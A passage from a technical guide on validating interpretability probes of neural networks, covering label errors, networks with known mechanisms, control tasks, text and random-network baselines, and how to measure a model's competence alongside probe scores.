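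Spencer and colleagues describe a far larger error in one of their training sets. Of the 3,271 rows meant to teach the model to work with a proof system, only 66, about 2%, did so. The researchers had taken the labels from folder names, but people often store ordinary specifications in the same folders as proofs. The model trained on this set learned nothing about writing proofs. Anyone who probed it for that skill and found nothing could have blamed the network's size or the training method. Reading two random rows would have had a better than 99.9% chance of turning up a mislabeled one.

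Expert-made benchmarks have similar flaws. In 2026, OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 frequently failed problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. The same year, Epoch AI published an update to its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

### Models with a known mechanism

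Checking the labels establishes what the network should output but not how the network computes it, so researchers still can't tell whether a probe has found a real intermediate step. One solution is to test the probe on a network designed to use a known mechanism.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without any training. The compiler gives each variable in the program its own directions in the activations. One example program computes what fraction of the symbols so far are "x". The compiled network has activations of 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the current symbol is "x", and one holds the fraction.

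The researchers also know which layer computes each number. The first attention layer does nothing, and the feed-forward layer after it computes whether the current symbol is "x". The second attention layer then averages this over the positions so far to get the fraction. A probe for the fraction should succeed after the second attention layer. If it does equally well before that layer, the fault is in the probe, the data or the code. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing probes this way but leave it to future work.

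A probe that reads a compiled network perfectly may still fail on an ordinary trained one, where features can share directions. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero and that no two features share the same directions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled networks more realistic by training a projection that compresses the variables into fewer dimensions, but Gupta and colleagues note that this leaves in place the components that do nothing.

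Gupta and colleagues instead trained 86 small transformers, each to follow a chosen mechanism. In 85 of them, the mechanism comes from a compiled program. In the other, it is a simplified version of a mechanism that earlier researchers had described in the language model GPT-2.

The training relies on swapping activations between two inputs. Suppose the chosen program for the toy task first computes A, the sum of the first two numbers, and then adds the other two and takes the remainder modulo 7. The researcher assigns A to one component of the network, such as an attention head. For the input (3, 5, 6, 2), A is 8 and the answer is 2. For the input (1, 1, 4, 2), A is 2. Running the program on the first input with A from the second gives (2 + 6 + 2) modulo 7, which is 3. The network should also output 3 when the researcher makes the same swap in the component assigned to A.

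The full training loss has three parts:

loss = w₁ × task loss + w₂ × swap loss + w₃ × strictness loss

The task loss measures ordinary errors in the outputs. The swap loss is high when the network and the program give different answers after the same swap. For the strictness loss, the researcher swaps a component that has no role in the program, and the network should still give its original answer of 2. Gupta and colleagues added the strictness loss because networks trained with only the first two losses could pass every swap test while components outside the chosen mechanism still affected the output.

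They trained each of their 16 main networks until it got every validation example right on both kinds of swap. In follow-up work, Evan Anders swapped random groups of unassigned components during training, out of concern that two of them might still compensate for each other if only one was swapped at a time.

Gupta and colleagues report two signs that their networks are more realistic than compiled ones. The weights they compared were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network. A method that searches for a network's important components also behaved more like it does on ordinarily trained networks. They used the 16 networks to compare several such search methods. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, although an earlier comparison had found little difference between the two.

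That result also shows why the objection still has some merit. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes inside the network. The gradients in these networks were unusually small. Gupta and colleagues suspect the cause was training until the swap tests were perfect, so an artefact of the training may have put this method at a disadvantage. They describe the collection as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on such simple networks won't work on large ones. That claim seems too strong if a method can fail because of small gradients that ordinary networks don't have.

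Knowing the mechanism is also not enough to identify every component from which a probe can read A. The strictness loss penalizes unassigned components only for changing the output, so a probe may still read A correctly from one of them.

A network with a known mechanism is a good test of the probing code. If a probe can't recover a variable that a compiler has written into a known direction, the researcher should find out why before using the probe on a network whose mechanism is unknown.

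### Faults that appear only after training

Some faults can't be found by checking the labels. Early versions of Spencer and colleagues' training data included examples that began with long comments. The model learned to write comments too, and it often reached its 512-token limit before finishing the specification. Removing the comments from the training examples raised the share of outputs with valid syntax by 5 percentage points.

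A small pilot run can catch this kind of problem. The researcher trains a small network for a short time, reads its outputs on a few hand-worked cases, and runs the complete probing code on its activations. In the shifted example, they would enter 3, 5, 6, 2 and get back 0, 3, 1, 0. They would see the problem even if both label scripts contained the same misreading of the description.

Piloting the labelling process is also worthwhile. Pinjari and Saint-Germain inspected the labels produced by their first instructions and found that fewer than one in ten were correct on attacked records. They rewrote the instructions before accepting any records.

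A pilot can miss faults that appear only in long sequences or late in training, so it doesn't replace the other checks.

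## Control experiments on trained models

A probe can score high for the wrong reason even after a researcher has checked the labels and trained a competent network. Each control experiment tests for one such reason. None of the controls below requires retraining the network. Most reuse the saved activations, and the others need extra passes through a network.

| Control | How to run it | Explanation it removes | What it leaves open |
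| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control task | Give every distinct item, such as a word, an arbitrary fixed label and train the same probe on these labels | The probe memorised a label for each item | Surface cues that follow a simple rule |
| Shuffled labels | Reassign the labels at random among the examples and refit the probe, many times | Luck, label frequencies, picking the best of many layers | Anything really linked to the labels, including wording |
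| Text baseline | Train a classifier on the words, length or format of the same examples | Cues that this classifier can read | Cues that it can't read |
| Embedding-layer probe | Train the same probe on the network's input, before the first layer | Single words give the answer away | Cues spread over several words |
| Untrained-model baseline | Run the same probe on the same architecture with random weights | The architecture passes on enough of the input | Training only made the input easier to read |
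| Random direction | Replace the probe's direction with random ones of equal length | Any direction would do as well | Surface cues |
| Held-out source or template | Train the probe on all sources but one and test it on the last | Cues found in only some sources | Cues that all the sources share |

For language data, the text baseline and the held-out source are usually the most important controls, because a probe can pass the other five even if it detects only wording or format.

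### Labels that a probe can only memorise

Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks, and their main test used part-of-speech tags. In the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated English sentences, each word has one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The real task is to predict a word's tag from the activation at that word.

For the control task, they gave every distinct word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags, drawn at random according to the tags' real frequencies. The word keeps this tag wherever it appears, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition and "the" as a past-tense verb. Grammar doesn't help to predict these random tags, but a probe can memorise them from the training sentences and use them on the test sentences because each word's tag is fixed. The best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus lucky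 guesses on the rest.

Hewitt and Liang trained the same kinds of probe on both tasks, using the first layer of ELMo above its word-level input.

| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

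Selectivity is the first score minus the second. The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but those with large hidden layers can memorise nearly anything, so their accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe by switching off random parts of it during training, didn't help the largest probe. A dropout rate of 40% lowered its selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better and barely reduced accuracy.

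Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe scored higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may score higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there and helps it guess a tag.

Selectivity is useful for comparing probes on the same pair of tasks, but much less useful across tasks. A selectivity of 26.0 does not mean that 26 points of the accuracy come from the network. For grammatical dependencies, Hewitt and Liang used a control task with only three arbitrary rules: a word attaches to itself, to the first word or to the last. The probe with one hidden layer scored 93.0% on this control and 92.3% on the real task, a selectivity of −0.7. This doesn't prove that ELMo lacks syntax, since three rules may be easier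 to learn than real grammar.

In the toy network, the choice of item matters a great deal. The activation at the second position depends only on the first two numbers, so it can take just 49 different values. The running total there is a fixed table from 49 pairs to seven remainders, and a control task replaces it with a random table. A linear probe with 128 weights per answer can usually fit any labelling of 49 activations. It would probably score close to 100% on both tables, so a perfect score at this position provides no useful evidence. At the fourth position there are 2,401 sequences, and the same probe can't fit a random table that large.

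At the fourth position, if the researcher keeps the test sequences out of training, as good practice requires, no probe can predict their arbitrary labels better than chance. Every probe then scores about 14% on the control, so selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. Hewitt and Liang's control works because the same words appear in both the training and test splits.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used a control of this weaker kind. The study is about function vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to make it perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. To test whether the answers could also be read from the activations, Nadaf trained 1,272 probes, covering every second layer of six models on 12 tasks. Each probe had 1,024 hidden units and was scored correct if the right answer was among its top ten guesses. The test inputs never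 occurred in training, and for each probe Nadaf trained a matching probe on shuffled pairings of inputs and answers.

Of the 1,272 probes, 591 scored at least 95% on their training data. Only 165 of these also scored at least 50% on new inputs. The other 426, nearly three quarters of the 591, scored below 10%, so they had only memorised their training data. Nadaf describes this as exactly what control tasks are for, but testing on new inputs had already exposed the problem, since a probe that only memorises fails that test even without a control.

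The control did reveal a different fault. One task is to predict the typical colour of an object, and the labels include only about eight colours. A probe that lists the same common colours for every input will usually include the right one in its ten guesses. On this task the probes scored between 82% and 88% across the six models, but their twins scored between 88% and 99%. Nadaf required a selectivity of at least 0.05, so all six results failed.

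This is a good reason to distrust the high scores, but poor evidence that the colour was missing from the activations. The twin scored above 95% on three of the models, so even a perfect probe could not have reached the required selectivity. Counting only the probe's first guess would have left more room for a real difference.

### Shuffled labels

In a shuffled-label control, the researcher randomly reassigns the labels among the examples, retrains the probe, and repeats this perhaps 100 times. The same word can now have different labels in different sentences, so memorising words no longer helps at test time. The scores show what the whole procedure produces when the labels are unrelated to the examples.

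The researcher has to repeat every step after each shuffle, including any choice of layer. Suppose a model has 40 layers, the test set has 100 examples with balanced yes-or-no labels, and the probes learn nothing. Each layer's score then has a standard error of 5 points around 50%. If the 40 scores were independent, the best would average about 61%. Scores from neighbouring layers tend to be correlated, which reduces this inflation but rarely removes it. If the researcher also picks the best of the 40 layers after each shuffle, the shuffled scores are inflated in the same way, so the comparison is fair.

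Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tested whether it matters if the probe is refitted after each shuffle. The paper is about contamination, where a model has seen a benchmark's questions during training. In simulated data with no contamination, a method that kept one fitted probe and resampled the examples gave false alarms up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% for a method that refitted the probe after each shuffle.

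Shuffling is easy and worth doing, but it is a weak control. As with the medical questions, a probe that relies only on the wording would still pass.

### When each label has its own dataset

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B, a language model with 40 layers, represents deduction, induction and abduction differently. Deduction applies a general rule, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation of an observation. They took 250 questions for each kind of reasoning from a different benchmark: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction. A linear probe at layer 32 told the three apart with 100% accuracy, and none of 5,000 shuffles matched it, but this result is very little evidence that the model represents the three kinds of reasoning differently.

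But the benchmarks also differ in topic, style and format. For example, αNLI questions have two answer options and the others have four. A probe that recognised the benchmark would also score 100%. Shuffling can't expose this, and a control task probably wouldn't either, because a linear probe can learn to tell two options from four without much capacity to memorise. When Sahoo and colleagues left out αNLI, so that every question had four options, accuracy stayed near perfect, so the number of options was not the only difference a probe could use.

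Their main control tried to remove the format from the activations. They fitted a linear regression that predicted each activation from its benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response, then subtracted this prediction and trained new probes on what remained. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they concluded that the separation came entirely from format.

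That conclusion is too strong. Each benchmark supplies only one kind of reasoning, so subtracting the effect of the benchmark also subtracts any linear effect of the kind of reasoning. The same procedure would erase the running total from a perfect toy network. Suppose the researcher averages the activations for each of the seven totals and subtracts that average from every activation with that total. The seven groups would then have the same average, so a linear probe trained on them would score about 14%, however well the network had computed the total.

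Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their regression may remove real signal. They leave for future work a milder version that regresses out only the number of options and the response length. Until someone runs it, the fall to chance is no more informative about reasoning than the original 100%.

They also compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of the three kinds. The reasoning was closest to the intended kind in 42.5% of cases, which they call near random. But with 750 questions, 42.5% is about five standard errors above chance, so the written reasoning does differ somewhat, though the difference may only reflect the topics of the questions.

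In a better dataset, an example's source would not determine its label. Each kind of reasoning should appear in at least two formats, and each format should contain at least two kinds of reasoning. The researcher can then train a probe on some formats and test it on others. Researchers could also look for different kinds of reasoning within one benchmark, as Sahoo and colleagues suggest.

### Text baselines

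A text baseline is the most direct check for surface cues. It should use the same examples and splits as the probe, and it should be strong, because a weak baseline makes any probe look good. Researchers can try baselines that use word counts, pairs of neighbouring words, length, punctuation, and the source or template of each example, and compare the probe with the best one.

Even a simple baseline needs checking. Sahoo and colleagues report that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%. It should have scored 66.7%, by recognising every αNLI question and assigning all the others to one of the two remaining kinds. The reported figure is probably wrong, and it makes the number of options, the most obvious cue, look harmless.

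Text baselines have been especially damaging to results in contamination research. A common design compares text from before a model's training cutoff, which the model may have seen, with text from after it, which the model can't have seen. But texts from different years also differ in topic and vocabulary. Braun recounts that earlier researchers separated several such datasets well with classifiers that didn't use the model.

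Braun also points to a contamination probe that scored an AUROC of 0.698 on text split by date. On examples from a single dataset, without a split by date, it scored only 0.540 and 0.519, close to chance. The second test used different models, which had been trained on the text only once or twice, so the dates may not account for the whole difference. Still, the high score alone is no evidence that the probe detects memory of the training data.

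One text baseline may not suit every layer. Braun found that the accuracy of a baseline meant to capture surface differences varied by up to 29.1 percentage points across the layers of Pythia models. A cue can therefore become easier to read as it passes through the network. If a probe's accuracy rises from layer 5 to layer 20 while the text baseline stays constant, the rise may come from easier access to the cue rather than new computation.

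The baseline is also an estimate with its own random error. In one of Braun's tests, the probe beat its baseline with a p-value of 0.0075 (the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real effect). After Braun included the variation in the baseline, the p-value rose to 0.0745 and the result was no longer significant at the usual 0.05 level. Researchers should therefore recompute the baseline on several random splits and report how much it varies.

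### Probing the input embeddings

A network first converts each token to a list of numbers called an embedding. At this stage, no layer has combined information from different positions, so a probe on the embeddings tests whether the answer is available from single tokens. In the toy case, the embedding at the fourth position contains only the current number. Every total is equally likely whatever that number is, so the probe should score 14%. If it scores higher, the researcher should look for a leak.

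In language models, this control can fail because of where the researcher takes the activation. Sahoo and colleagues used the last token of the prompt, and all their prompts ended with the same words. The embedding at that position is identical for every question, so a probe on it scores at chance no matter how obvious the cues are elsewhere in the prompt. Their accuracy was near chance in the early layers and rose with depth. Attention would produce the same curve by carrying clues about the format to the last position, so the rise doesn't establish that the model gradually works out what kind of reasoning it needs.

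Averaging the embeddings over the whole prompt gives a fairer baseline because it includes every word. It loses word order, though, so the researcher still needs a text baseline that can represent phrases.

### Holding out a source or template

A probe that relies on the peculiarities of one source should do worse on a source it wasn't trained on. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. They probed language models for five features of a person's conduct, such as whether the person acted intentionally or could have prevented the outcome. Part of their data consists of stories they wrote from templates covering eight types of scenario. They trained each probe on seven types and tested it on the eighth.

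If most stories about an artillery exercise involve someone acting under orders, a probe could do well on other artillery stories by recognising military vocabulary, but that vocabulary would help little on a different type of scenario. Yu and colleagues also kept the Chinese and English versions of their data apart, so that a probe could not be trained on a story and then tested on its translation. For their second set of stories, adapted from posts by real users, they used ordinary random splits, which protect less well against shared wording.

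Holding out a source does not remove cues that all the sources share. If every template expressed intention with the word "planned", the probe would pass by detecting that word. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by varying the phrasing and avoiding explicit labels. Failure on the new source can also be ambiguous, because the network may represent the same property differently there. In that case the probe does not work as a general detector, but a probe trained on the new source could still find the property.

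The method also requires every label to occur in more than one source. In the study of reasoning types, removing a benchmark would remove a whole label from the training data, so this control is impossible there.

### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network can still pass on much of the information in its input. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word-level input through layers with random weights. A linear probe on the result identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for the trained second layer, so by accuracy alone, training seems to have added almost nothing.

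Selectivity gave a different result, at 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the random one. Arbitrary labels were harder to memorise from the trained layer, which suggests that word identity was harder to read there. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe must have used something else the network had learned about grammar. This is plausible, but a probe needs only the part of a word's identity relevant to its tag, and their control doesn't measure that part separately.

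*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes making the comparison with random networks a standard test for all explanations of neural networks, including probes. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, found some that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

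The proposed test works as follows. The researcher chooses a test statistic T, a number that measures how well an explanation fits. For a probe, this can be its accuracy on test examples. The researcher computes T on the trained network, then creates B networks with the same architecture and random weights, and repeats the entire analysis on each. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

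Suppose a probe on the trained network scores 95%. If 2 of 100 random networks score 95% or more, the p-value is 3/101, or about 0.03. If none do, it is 1/101, or about 0.01. Adding 1 to both counts keeps the rate of false alarms from exceeding the chosen threshold. With only 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The researchers applied this to three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each. In the first, linear probes predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative from BERT's average activations. Probes on every trained layer did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on the random networks. Reviews often contain words like "terrible" or "wonderful", and random layers preserve enough information about these words for a probe to use.

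In the second task, the probes predicted parts of speech, and only the middle layers beat the random networks. The researchers point out that the early and late layers may still contain the information. Much of it was already available in the words, and the test measures only what the trained network adds.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. This time the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and a probe after the random layers explained about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was far larger than chance could explain. But a good part of the model's apparent map was already in the embeddings. If the researchers had also randomised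 the embeddings, the test could not have shown which part of the network was responsible.

Other kinds of randomised network are useful for testing different claims, so the choice of network should depend on the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests randomising one block of layers, using a partly trained checkpoint, or rotating the activations at random. Rotation doesn't help with an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights in the same way gives exactly the same predictions, and the rotated activations will therefore score as well as the original ones.

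A trained network that scores no higher than random networks may still have computed the property, because random networks can score well from the wording alone. In that case, it is better to rerun the test on examples whose wording doesn't reveal the answer, such as sarcastic reviews. A trained network that scores higher may only have learned to arrange the input in a way that is easier for a linear probe to use, so the untrained baseline can't replace a text baseline.

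The same problem affects methods that use no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. They then read the texts that most strongly activate each direction, and call the direction an interpretable feature if the texts have something in common. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that in 2025 Heap and colleagues found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights.

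Even a random network gives similar activations to similar inputs, so texts that share a word may well activate the same direction. A person who reads those texts will see a real pattern, but it comes from the texts. Finding readable features is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned concepts. Researchers need to train a second autoencoder on a random network and show what the trained network adds by comparison.

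### Random directions

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property reads one direction in activation space. A simple control is to score random directions of the same length in its place. If they do as well as the probe, the probe's direction isn't special.

Random directions rarely score as well as the probe. Activations in Qwen3-14B have 5,120 dimensions, so a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular one. It will usually score near chance for whatever property the researcher is testing, including prompt length. A random direction scoring at chance therefore does not rule out that the probe relies on a surface cue. A probe that had learned only to distinguish two-option questions from four-option ones would easily beat random directions.

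Random directions are more useful in interventions, where the researcher adds a direction to the activations and observes the output. Any large enough disturbance can change an answer, and adding random directions of equal size measures how often this happens. Sahoo and colleagues tried to shift the model from one kind of reasoning to another on questions it had got wrong. Their chosen direction corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. Five of the 20 did at least as well as the chosen direction, so the p-value is (1 + 5)/(20 + 1), or 0.286.

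They take this to confirm that the direction plays no part in reasoning. But they used at most 15 questions, so each question changes the score by about 7 points or more, and the experiment could easily miss a real effect.

Yu and colleagues add a second comparison, a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels. They match its size, layer and position to the real probe's direction. This is a closer control than a random direction, because fitting a probe, even to meaningless labels, tends to produce a direction along which the activations vary. If the real direction changes the output more than this one, the difference comes from the labels. It may still come from wording that correlates with the labels, and only the choice of examples can rule that out.

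## Measuring the model's competence beside the probe

All the controls so far test the probe. The researcher also needs to know whether the network can do the task, because the same probe score means different things in a network that adds correctly and in one that guesses. A competence gate checks this before anyone interprets the probe. The researcher runs the network on the probe's test items, with the same prompt format and a fixed scoring rule, and compares its accuracy with a pass mark set in advance.

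### Is 58 out of 100 better than guessing?

Suppose a language model judges whether sentences are grammatical, half of them are, and it gets 58 out of 100 right. With p = 0.58, n = 100 and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula for a 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives (0.599 ± 0.099)/1.038, or about 0.48 to 0.67. The interval includes 0.50, so the result doesn't rule out guessing. Somebody flipping a coin would get 58 or more right about 7% of the time.

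With 580 right out of 1,000, the interval shrinks to 0.55–0.61 and excludes chance, but the model could still be guessing on most sentences. If it can solve a fraction k of the sentences and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. An accuracy of 58% means k = 16%, so 420 of the 580 right answers are lucky guesses. A pass mark should therefore be well above chance, and it is safer to apply it to the lower end of the interval. For the lower end to reach the toy network's 99% mark, the network must get about 380 fresh sequences right without an error.

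*Before the Choice* used a preregistered pass mark of 70% on a choice between two actions. A small Qwen model got 9 out of 16 right, so the planned probing study did not go ahead with that model. Sixteen items are very few for such a gate. The interval around the model's score runs from 0.33 to 0.77, and a model with a true accuracy of 75% would fail 37% of the time. Stopping was probably right, though, because the model was also near chance on harder versions of the task. Of three larger models tried next, two scored 61% and 55%. The third, Gemma-4-31B-it, got 40 out of 40, and then 60 out of 60 on a separate set of problems.

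### The score depends on how you ask

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked language models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50% and it would fail any competence gate based on its answers.

The model always answered "yes" because its next-word score for "yes" was higher than its score for "no" on every item. But the gap between the two scores ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold for the gap on 29 of the 30 logical structures in the data and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose to 81.0%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 81.4%.

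Qwen3-8B, a larger model, failed differently. It scored 84.8% when it could write freely, with 113 of its 1,200 replies containing neither "yes" nor "no", and 94.3% when the researchers compared only its scores for those two words. When the answers were arbitrary letters, Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.03 in one configuration. This is far below chance, so the model could tell valid from invalid conclusions but attached the wrong letters.

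Researchers should fix the prompt and scoring rule before running the gate, and report the AUROC of the output scores as well as the accuracy of the answers. *Before the Choice* compared only the model's scores for the two actions, even when the model's most likely first word was something else, such as "To".

### Probe right or wrong, model right or wrong

Two accuracy figures don't show whether the probe and the model fail on the same items. For that, the researcher has to count the four combinations. These counts are invented, for 1,000 sentences in the grammar task:

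| Invented counts | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe right | 520 | 230 | 750 |
| Probe wrong | 60 | 190 | 250 |
| Total | 580 | 420 | 1,000 |

When the probe and the model are both right, the activation contains the answer in a form the probe can read, and the model outputs it. Both may still rely on the same surface cue, and some of the model's right answers are probably luck.

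**When the model is right and the probe is wrong**, the answer may be in another layer, at another position, or in a form that this kind of probe can't decode. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* cites an example from Nadaf's study of function vectors. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vectors steered the output although three decoding methods failed to recover the answer. The model may also have guessed, or the probe may have made an ordinary mistake.

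**Model wrong, probe right.** Researchers are most interested in these items because they seem to show knowledge that the model doesn't express. Ravulapalli and Chadha measure the probe's accuracy on such items at successive checkpoints. But there are more ordinary explanations. The model's threshold may be off, or its reply may be in the wrong format. The probe may have done the computation itself or picked up a surface cue. A wrong label can also put an item in this group, because a correct answer from the model then counts as wrong, and a probe that has learned the grader's systematic errors counts as right.

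**If the network and the probe are both wrong,** the item may be hard or its label may be wrong. When there are more than two possible answers, comparing the two wrong answers helps. Suppose the correct total is 2, and both the toy network and the probe output 4. The network has probably computed 4, because two unrelated errors would match only about one time in six. Researchers can also train two new probes on separate halves of the training data. If the new probes disagree on the items that the original probe got wrong, the original was probably guessing on those items.

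On a two-way task, if the model gets an item wrong and the probe disagrees with it, the probe is right. A coin flip would be right on about 210 of the model's 420 errors in the invented table, so the probe's 230 is unimpressive on its own. But a coin flip would be wrong on about 290 of the 580 items the model got right, and the probe was wrong on only 60. Whether the probe beats the model depends on the two cells where they disagree, 230 and 60.

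A table of this kind can be worked out from the percentages that Villuri and colleagues report for Qwen3-4B. The model got 82 of the 1,200 items wrong. The probe was right on 52 of those and wrong on about 30 of the items that the model got right. Overall, the probe got 22 more items right than the model, a difference of less than 2 percentage points, and unlike the model it had labelled examples to learn from.

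### Keeping only the correct answers

Many researchers probe only the items that the model got right. *Before the Choice* started with 4,800 test problems and dropped 1,000 wrong answers and nine ties, which left 3,791. This makes sense for studying successful computation, but the remaining items are no longer a random sample.

Keeping only the items the model gets right can change the mix of labels. Suppose 500 of 1,000 sentences are grammatical, and the model gets 95% of those right but only 40% of the others. The researcher keeps 475 grammatical sentences and 200 ungrammatical ones, so a probe that always predicts "grammatical" scores about 70%. With Qwen3-0.6B, which always answered "yes", this filter would leave only valid conclusions, and a probe would have nothing to distinguish.

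Difficulty changes too. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) analyses this for tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, and the formula also works for probes. Let A be 1 when the probe is right and 0 otherwise, and let C be the same for the model. Then

accuracy on kept items − accuracy on all items = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

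where the covariance is the average of A × C minus the product of the two averages. For example, let half the items be easy and half hard. The model gets 95% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones right, the probe gets 90% and 50%, and within each group their errors are unrelated. Over all items, the model is right 65% of the time, the probe is right 70% of the time, and both are right 51.5% of the time. The covariance is 0.515 − 0.65 × 0.70 = 0.06, and dividing by 0.65 gives 0.09. Dropping the model's errors therefore raises the probe's score from 70% to 79%, although neither the probe nor the network has changed.

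The bias disappears only if the covariance is zero, which is unlikely when the same items are hard for both.

A correct answer also doesn't show how the model got it. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) separates recall of memorised facts from guesses and from shallow rules that happen to give the right answer, such as assuming that somebody with an Italian name was born in Italy. Averaging over all correct answers mixes these cases, and a probe may work on one kind and fail on another.

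Some measurements need to be restricted to questions that the unmodified model answers correctly. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) intervenes on neurons in medical language models and measures how far the margin in favour of the right answer falls. It uses only these questions because the margin is already negative on those the model gets wrong. Changes in accuracy need to be measured on the full set, because accuracy on the filtered questions starts at 100% and an intervention could never appear to improve it.

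It is best to report a probe's score both on all items and on the items the model answers correctly, and to recompute the chance rate and text baseline for each set.

### Probing a network that can't do the task

Suppose the toy network outputs the right total only 14% of the time, and a linear probe also scores 14% at every layer. The researcher can infer almost nothing from this about where the network will compute the total once it has learned to add. The activations may not contain the total yet, and a bug in the probing code could produce the same scores. If the network were right 99% of the time, the probe's failure would be more informative. Something in the activations must then lead to the right answer, so the researcher could conclude that this kind of probe can't read the total at the places tested.

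A successful probe on an incompetent network is ambiguous too, because the probe may have done the adding itself.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe with a model's own answer on a test of introspection. OLMo 3 32B reads nine numbered sentences while the researchers add a vector to its activations at every word of one of them. The prompt then asks which sentence they altered, and the model's answer is the digit from 1 to 9 that it scores highest. The linear probe reads the activation at the last position before the answer and chooses among the same nine sentences, so chance accuracy is 11.1% for both.

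| State of the model | Vector added at | Probe | Model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | layer 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | layer 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | layer 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

In all three rows the vector was four times as long as a typical activation, and the probe read layer 24. With the model's random starting weights, the same probe already scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels, so the first row is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks. Attention carries a large disturbance to later positions even in an untrained network. Rubin and colleagues conclude that the location is so easy to read that a model can report it correctly without any broad ability to inspect its own computation. That seems right, and it is a useful warning for introspection research.

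The comparison also favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled trials while the model got no examples. Four examples raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the logic task from 50% to 81%. The model's 11.1% accuracy may also be due to a threshold problem. Every set of sentences appears nine times, each time with a different sentence altered, so a model that always answered "1" would score exactly 11.1%. Comparing the probe with all nine of the model's output scores would show whether those scores contain information that its answer loses.

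The gap also depends on the setting. Rubin and colleagues chose layer 0 and this strength after looking at a wider set of results, because the released model's own answers were best there. Someone who had tested only layer 6 could have concluded that the model is bad at this task.

### Probe scores and competence across 32 models

If networks with better probe scores also did the task better, researchers could use one measurement as a rough guide to the other. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this for grammar in 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to recover which words in a sentence depend on which. They measured competence with BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and a slightly altered, ungrammatical version, and the model is right if it gives the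 grammatical one the higher probability.

None of the three probes significantly predicted the models' overall BLiMP accuracy. For the structural probe, the best known of the three, a 10-point higher score went with 1.3 points higher BLiMP accuracy (p = 0.117), and the score explained about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models. For the probe that predicts each word's head, the slope was zero.

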